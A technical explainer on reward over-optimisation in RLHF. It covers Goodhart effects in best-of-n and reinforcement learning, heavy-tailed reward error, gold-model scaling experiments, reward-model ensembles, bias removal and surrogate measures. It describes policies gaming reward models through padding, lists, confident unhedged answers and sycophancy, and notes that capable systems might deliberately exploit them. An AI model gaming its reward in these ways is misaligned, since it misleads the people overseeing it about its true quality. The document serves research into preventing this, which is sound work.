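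The reward model needs comparisons that include C, which the starting model rarely writes. More comparisons of A with B would not help. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say that strong optimisation generally pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered. Gao and colleagues explain overlong answers, the earlier example of Goodhart's law, in the same way.

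Selection can also do harm without any rare response like C, if scores vary more among bad answers than among good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses questions with checkable answers. Suppose correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers helps, since correct answers score better on average. Among many answers, however, the most extreme scores come from the group with the wider spread. The paper estimates the n at which the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one as

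n* ≈ exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

This is about 7 in the example. If the wrong answers' scores had a standard deviation of 1.25, it would be about 3,000. The formula is a rough approximation, especially for small n, but it shows how sensitive the safe amount of selection is to the spread of scores among wrong answers. A developer cannot calculate that amount from the reward model's average accuracy alone.

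### Heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty, which is meant to limit such damage, can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are rare but not negligible.

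The proof relies on the fact that making a very rare event slightly less rare adds little KL divergence. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could produce responses with errors above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases and otherwise behave like the starting model. Its average reward would rise by about 10 points or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. With errors above a million in one case out of 100,000, it could gain the same 10 points at a divergence of only 0.0003. True quality would hardly change, because the policy's responses would almost always be the ones the starting model would have produced. With a light tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), gaining 10 points in this way requires a divergence of about 10 however large t is.

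Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. This result extends the selection example to the penalised objective used in training.

The heavy-tail result shows that bad policies with high reward and tiny KL divergence exist, but not that reinforcement learning would find them. Kwa and colleagues think problems are more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some do. A policy that cannot move further from the starting model can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and may lose some ordinary quality in the process. A bounded reward rules out the effect, but in a task like share trading, where real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, a bound would also hide the outcomes that matter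 most.

Best-of-n is safer in this respect because n limits how much more likely a rare response can become. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of heavy tails, best-of-n rewards grow no faster than a power of log n. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, a method that estimates the shape of the reward's tail and uses the estimate to set how cautiously it selects a response.

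The available evidence suggests that current reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, and their scores looked roughly normal in most tests. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score as highly as possible. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward despite a KL divergence of over 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it cannot rule out rarer and more extreme errors.

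If light tails are typical, heavy-tailed error does not explain why true quality falls in practice. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the error must depend on quality, as it does in the three-response example.

### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring the fall directly would take a great many human labels, because researchers would need a reliable estimate of quality at many levels of optimisation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by using a *gold reward*, a fixed scoring model that stands in for the target judgement. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and tracked the gold score.

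The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two short formulas fit the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The gain from selecting the best of n samples on a normally distributed score is roughly proportional to d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the average maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n) and the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α measures this initial gain, and β measures how quickly it shrinks. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to independent error, and they attribute β mostly to failures outside the reward model's training data.

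Setting the slope of each curve to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The best-of-n gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If best-of-n peaked at a KL divergence of 2, the peak would be at best-of-19, and the policy would be back at its starting quality by about best-of-8,100.

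Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep gain at the start of training.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the researchers could treat α as the same for every size, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average loss was 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Three more passes over the same data reduced it only to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. A team with very few labels therefore cannot make up for the shortage by training longer.

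Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, partly because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

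Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reviews studies of DPO and similar methods in which performance declined after the KL divergence passed a certain point. Versions that sampled new responses during training performed better at the same divergence.

New labels on the current policy's responses, the remedy from the previous section, should postpone the peak. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to k rounds of training, each with a new reward model and an equal share of the distance. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the gold gain increases by β · d · log k. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of one. That estimate is probably too high, because it relies on the steep early part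 of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. The extra rounds leave α unchanged, so they do not reduce the loss from independent error.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in which the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy.

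Their theory treats alignment as choosing from a long list of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the list relevant. The comparisons are the only information about the rewards, and the starting policy chooses without any. For any policy trained on those comparisons,

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

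The proof sets two separate limits on the gain, so the smaller one applies. The KL limit holds because the starting policy seldom picks responses with very high rewards, so making them common increases the KL divergence from that policy. A standard inequality then gives gain ≤ K/t + t·s²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected quality is only average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

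Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, for example by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. With 300,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of 774 responses, from which the policy picks the best relevant one. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same rate of growth, although it may take many more comparisons to appear.

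Because of the logarithm, extra data is much less valuable than you would expect from its price. The table shows the ceiling for p = 1, meaning that every comparison is relevant to every prompt.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain (standard deviations) | KL divergence at which data becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 6,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| 60,000 | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 13.3 |

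Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only about 37 per cent. The gain is larger when less of the data is relevant, and is 84 per cent when p is 0.01.

This affects the choice between human and AI labels. At the first section's prices, $3,000 buys 3,000 human labels or 300,000 AI labels. With p at 1, the larger set raises the ceiling by about 24 per cent. If the AI judge's bias removes more than about a fifth of the policy's gain, human labels are the better choice, assuming they are unbiased and both policies come equally close to their ceilings.

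Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama 3.3, much larger than the gold model in the 2022 experiments. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairwise comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they picked the response with the highest proxy score out of n, and recorded the highest average gold gain each proxy reached as n varied. They also tested a smoother rule that favours high-scoring responses without always choosing the top one, as idealised reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would.

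A straight line in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold gain. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent for a line in log M, 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for M. These results are strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but much weaker evidence that gains follow √(log M) rather than log M. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the line in √(log M) explained 95 or 96 per cent, and a line in log M fitted about as well.

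The fitted lines also had a free starting point and slope, so the fit tests the shape of the growth but does not confirm the 37 per cent figure. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. The gold scores were not quite normally distributed, but the formula still fitted. Nobody has yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and Aouad and colleagues leave both to future work.

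### Choosing a KL budget

The same theory implies that K, the limit on how far the policy can move, should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller limit leaves possible gains unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation without raising the maximum possible gain. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 more KL divergence. In best-of-n, that means doubling n, so the number of candidates should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

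The rule does not determine the size of the budget. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1, the upper bound implies a useful KL divergence of up to 13.3 (roughly best-of-1,600,000), while the construction that ranks 774 responses provides no further information beyond about 6.7 (roughly best-of-2,100). The true value of p is also unknown. Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak changes with more data, but did not check whether a budget set by the rule matches the peak.

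Their theory explains little about the fall after the peak. The proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected reward given all the comparisons. Optimising this proxy harder never makes the policy worse on average, though the gain levels off. Real reward models overrate some responses, and the theory does not include that error.

A budget also does not carry over from one set-up to another. Gao and colleagues' results show that best-of-n and reinforcement learning need different budgets. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports large differences even within a single family of models. Under a variant of RLHF without a KL penalty, the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached similar divergences without immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely over-optimised.

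A team can instead estimate the peak from its own human labels. Suppose people rate best-of-6 responses (where d is 1) as 0.8 standard deviations better than ordinary ones, and best-of-147 responses (where d is 2) as 1.2 better. The best-of-n curve through these points has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and peaks at d = 2.5, or about best-of-1,400. If the second measurement were 1.1 instead, the estimated peak would drop to about best-of-220. Two noisy measurements are too few to rely on, so it is safer to collect labels as optimisation increases and stop when the gains disappear.

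*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed KL penalty with one that weakened over successive rounds of training. The weakening penalty gave better gold scores. Keeping the penalty's strength fixed but resetting the frozen reference copy to the latest policy after each round gave better scores still. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy close to the good responses it has just found, whereas a weaker penalty lets it move away in any direction.

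### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

So far, "variance" has meant chance error, which is better when low. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a different quantity called *reward variance*, which is how widely a reward model's scores differ across the responses that the policy is likely to write to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning needs this kind of variance because training makes a response more likely when its score is above the policy's average. If every response scores between 7.0 and 7.1, the policy gets almost no guidance on what to change.

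Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed to raise the reward by a given amount scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. This holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but nearly flat reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The table compares some of these reward models, with scores converted to a common scale.

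| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies, and in some cases fell. A less accurate reward model with well-separated scores can therefore work better, but only in a short training run.

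After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in the gold score, and an average of reward variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but Razin and colleagues caution that this is not a general rule, since the comparison included a model built to have high accuracy and low reward variance.

An inaccurate reward model with high reward variance is no better. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the widest spread of scores produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise by as much. The best reward model also depended on the policy. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark, such as the 76 per cent on UltraFeedback in the table, is therefore a poor guide to which reward model to train against.

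An AI judge that rates almost every answer 7 or 8 out of 10 may be very consistent, but a policy trained on its scores may still learn slowly. The narrow range of scores would not matter for best-of-n as long as the judge ranked the answers correctly, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. A team could therefore get good results from best-of-n and then disappointing results from reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

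### What gold models leave out

A gold model lets researchers measure the peak, but it replaces people with something much simpler. In most of these experiments, it labels the same input the same way every time, so there is no disagreement to average out. Aouad and colleagues added random noise to their labels, but not the lasting differences in taste between real raters.

The gold score can also be wrong. One of Gao and colleagues' examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, so the policy had improved by the experiment's own measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the gap between the reward model and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what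 people want. Their example of the second gap is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.

The proxy and the gold model are also more alike than a reward model and a person. In the 2022 experiments, both came from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models tend to be correlated. If the two overrate the same kind of response, the gold score will keep rising after a person would have noticed the responses getting worse, so peaks measured this way may come too late.

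A gold model gives a stock phrase the same score the hundredth time as the first, whereas a user who sees it in every reply may tire of it. It also scores text immediately, without information about what happens when someone acts on it, so it cannot detect over-optimisation of users' short-term ratings.

The policies in the 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable systems might do so, and warned that their curves could then stop predicting the gold score. If the gold score declines smoothly after its peak, developers have time to notice and stop training, but they may not have that time if a policy suddenly discovers how to exploit the reward model.

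## Averaging reward models and removing known biases

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, which should reduce the random errors that a policy can exploit. The benefit depends on how much of their error the models share.

### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several models' scores for a response into one reward. The first takes the mean and the second takes the minimum. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

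penalised mean = mean − λ · (variance of the scores)

The example below uses three reward models and λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments.

| Response | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unusual, very good | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
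| Off-topic | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Padded | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Model 1 badly overrates the off-topic response, and its score of 4.5 lifts that response's mean above those of both good responses. The minimum and the penalised mean reject the off-topic response, but the minimum is too cautious, because it ranks the plain response above the better, unusual one that Model 3 underrates. All three rules still put the padded response first. The models overrate it by about the same amount, so they hardly disagree and the penalty is close to zero.

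Taking the minimum score makes sense only if the models use the same scale. Preference comparisons do not set an absolute level for the scores, so one model might score every response to a prompt ten points below the others, and its score would always be the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

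Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part c that all k models share and a part u of its own. If the parts are independent, the error of the average has

variance = Var(c) + Var(u) / k

Adding models reduces only the second term. In the best-of-16 example of the previous section, an error variance of 1 limited the gain in true quality to 1.25 standard deviations, against 1.77 for a perfect reward model. If the models share half of that variance, averaging five of them raises the gain to 1.40, and averaging infinitely many raises it only to 1.45. If they share none of it, averaging five raises the gain to 1.62.

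### What the first ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiments with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and five smaller reward models learned from its comparisons. The five had 44 million parameters each in the main runs and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs the researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

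With best-of-n, all three rules improved on a single reward model's average final gold score, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline with the minimum or the penalised mean, even at n = 12,500. The plain mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy, probably because noise makes it more likely that one model greatly overrates a bad response.

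In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the score considerably.

This experiment gave ensembles favourable conditions, since the mislabelling was random and the gold model was right by definition. But the five models could still share errors, because they all learned from the same mislabelled comparisons. If the labels in that dataset favoured longer responses by chance, all five models would tend to overrate length. Their disagreement would not reveal this error, even though it counts as variance.

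Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human comparisons and were less optimistic. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. Each set of 25 was almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

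The researchers then built ensembles of five. A still larger reward model compared the summaries chosen by best-of-n with those of the starting policy:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five pretrained separately | 90% |

The choice of rule mattered less than separate pretraining. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others.

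In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores eventually fell in many runs, least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. A prompted PaLM 2 judge, which had not learned from the same human comparisons, detected more of this decline. The larger reward model had apparently learned some of the same errors as the ensembles it was evaluating.

Several of those errors were easy to see in the trained policies. On helpful dialogue, the share of answers with lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was instead factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The ensemble's members rewarded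 these changes too, so averaging did not prevent them.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation moving the policy far from the reward models' training data, where ensembles can underestimate uncertainty. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad in that data, but far from it they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

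### Newer ways to use uncertainty

Work from 2026 has given the penalties a clearer basis and looked for cheaper estimates of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one cautious reward for KL-penalised training:

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E averages over the possible rewards, such as the scores of an ensemble, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean and a β close to zero gives the minimum. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. A developer who weakens the KL penalty should therefore count disagreement more heavily. In the example, the off-topic response gets 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.11 at β = 0.1, while the padded response gets about 1.8 at both settings.

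Running several large reward models throughout training takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute needed by putting three output layers on one shared model, and still limited over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models with so much in common will also share many errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a single reward model that estimates its uncertainty about each response, and uses the estimate in the policy update. It calibrates the estimates by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set ranges that contain the observed value at a chosen rate. That rate is normally guaranteed only if new responses resemble the held-out ones, so the guarantee can fail as the policy changes during training.

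*RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models, says these models aim to estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited preference data. This uncertainty is variance, and an accurate estimate of it does not reveal a preference that all the raters share.

Ensembles of AI judges have the same limit. *Judging the Judges* (2026), on rubric-based rewards, reports that its ensemble reduces the biases of individual judges but not those they share. It also warns against filtering out responses on which judges disagree, since only one judge may notice a safety problem.

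More elaborate ways of combining reward models may work little better than taking the mean. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The five together chose a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than the average single model, but taking the minimum, penalising disagreement and weighting the models by their error correlations all failed to measurably beat the plain mean. The model writing the answers got only 3 per cent of them right, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences. In a separate test, averaging four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would have. The true figure may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured quality with another learned model, whose errors can't be distinguished from errors that the four share.

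### Subtracting a bias from the score

A developer who knows about a bias can try to remove it from a single reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the research institute Ai2 (AllenAI) and an older one based on DeBERTa. The first four were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard.

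To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to mathematics questions with correct answers that were first concise and then verbose. To test for a bias against uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four datasets. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer in the length test, and how many points of accuracy it lost when the correct answer was hedged.

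| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Verbose, corrected | Lost to hedging | Lost to hedging, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

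DeBERTa has the familiar preference for long answers. It cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually prefers the correct answer when that answer is verbose. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

The correction works on the reward model's *activations*, the list of numbers h that it computes from a response just before the final score. The researchers average h over responses with a feature, such as verbosity, and over matched responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p. They then remove that direction from every new response:

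h_corrected = h − α (p · h) p

where α is normally 1. Suppose the output layer is a weighted sum that subtracts half a point for each unit along p. A verbose answer with p · h = 3 and a concise one with p · h = 1 lose 1.5 and 0.5 points because of their length. The correction restores both amounts, and the verbose answer gains a point relative to the concise one. The reward model needs no retraining, and the corrected scores can go into best-of-n or reinforcement learning as before.

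Finding a direction took 500 examples on most datasets and 1,172 on BigBench, which combines 18 tasks. None of these needed a new human preference label, because the questions had known answers and the researchers could add the hedging phrase automatically. For each of 293 open-ended prompts, they generated 64 responses and contrasted the two longest with the two shortest. This is cheaper than correcting a judge with a sample of human labels, but the developer must first identify what causes the bias, which the human-sample method doesn't require.

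Removing the length, position and hedging biases together lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test set from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues count any loss reliably below 5 points as acceptable, which is a generous margin when the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa and the newer models benefited little.

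### Biases that the correction does not reach

All five models favoured answers in some positions in a list of options. The correction reduced this bias for some models but hardly changed it for others. In one multiple-choice test, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while the smallest Skywork model's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

Statements of confidence were harder to correct than hedging phrases. The researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred level correlated with the correctness of its choice. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for high confidence had contained useful information about when it was right.

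Sycophancy was hard to remove with this method for a similar reason. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models favoured the wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one set of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, while its agreement with users who corrected its mistakes fell from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. A linear classifier trained on the activations could not cleanly separate the two kinds of agreement in any of the five models, so no single direction marked only the harmful kind.

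The last bias is toward the style of particular language models. For each response, the researchers measured how much more probable it was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this may reflect quality, if that model assigns more probability to better text. Fein and colleagues consider style too entangled with content for a single global correction.

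### Corrections that create another bias

Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the response. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both shifts. Hedging adds words, and reward models already score confident answers higher, so the penalty and the reward model both favour answers without hedging. Some of the lost accuracy may also come directly from shorter answers.

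A standard benchmark would not have revealed this, because multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. For the proof, they construct four starting policies with identical benchmark results but different training outcomes. They recommend testing corrections with best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run from at least two starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs along with correctness. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported enough to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere. Their survey includes Fein and colleagues' method, which made open-ended responses worse for one of the five reward models.

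### Disagreement as a warning sign

Under Afrin and Shihab's model, the expected variance of the scores that k reward models give to a response is

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1) / k

The shared error c does not affect how much the models disagree, so if it doubles, the average becomes less accurate but the disagreement stays the same. Three scores near 1.8, like those for the padded response, are equally consistent with a response worth 1.8 and with one worth 0.2 that all three models score too high. Afrin and Shihab give a general proof that internal scores cannot distinguish these cases without outside evidence or further assumptions.

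Disagreement can still help to decide what people should check first. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate users and found that 58 per cent of the error variance was common to all the simulators. Even so, when the task was to estimate a difference, an invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a valid one 86 per cent of the time. Sending the most disputed estimates to people reduced the share of the rest that human data contradicted. However, about half of the remaining estimates stayed unresolved at every threshold tested, so low disagreement did not show that they were valid. The simulators only supplied estimates, whereas a policy in training moves towards responses that all its reward models overrate.

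Disagreement within an ensemble is more likely to expose a bias that its models don't share. Among Fein and colleagues' five models, DeBERTa favours verbose answers and the other four penalise them, so an ensemble of the five would disagree about length once their scores were on a common scale. All five penalise hedging, so their average would too, and the developer would see much less disagreement. Measuring this bias required pairs of answers that differed only in the hedging phrase.

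## Ratings given at once and ratings given after the outcome

The raters, judges and reward models in the earlier sections score a response before anyone has acted on it. This works for a summary, which a reader can check against the original. It is riskier for advice about a purchase or an illness, because the target judgement depends on what happens to the person who takes the advice. A *short-term rating* is one that a user or evaluator gives at once, without knowing the consequences. Cancer researchers have a similar problem when survival would take years to measure and they judge a drug by tumour size instead. Statisticians call this kind of substitute measure a *surrogate*, and they have worked out when it leads to the right conclusion.

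### When a short-term measure can replace the outcome

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets. An experiment shows how a treatment changed some short-term measures, but ends too early to show the long-term outcome. Historical records contain the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. The researchers use the records to estimate the *surrogate index*, which is the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term results:

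μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the long-term outcome, S the short-term measures and X background facts such as age. They calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare its average in the treated and untreated groups. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If the graduation rate in past records rises by 0.5 percentage points per mathematics point and 0.3 per reading point, the index predicts a gain of 2.6 percentage points.

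The prediction equals the true effect if three conditions hold. First, treatment in the experiment must be as good as random, given the background facts. Second, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the short-term measures, so that once you know someone's S and X, knowing whether they were treated doesn't help you predict Y. This is called the *surrogacy condition*. Third, the same short-term results must lead to the same average outcome in both datasets, which is called *comparability*.

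Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data. They set aside the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and estimated the effect there from the first six quarters, using records from three other sites. The result was close to the measured nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35 per cent smaller. An experiment would have needed about 2.4 times as many people to match that precision. Employment in year nine also depends on illness, house moves and factory closures unrelated to the training. The index averages over such events, so they add no noise. When the conditions hold, a good surrogate can therefore give a more precise estimate than the outcome itself.

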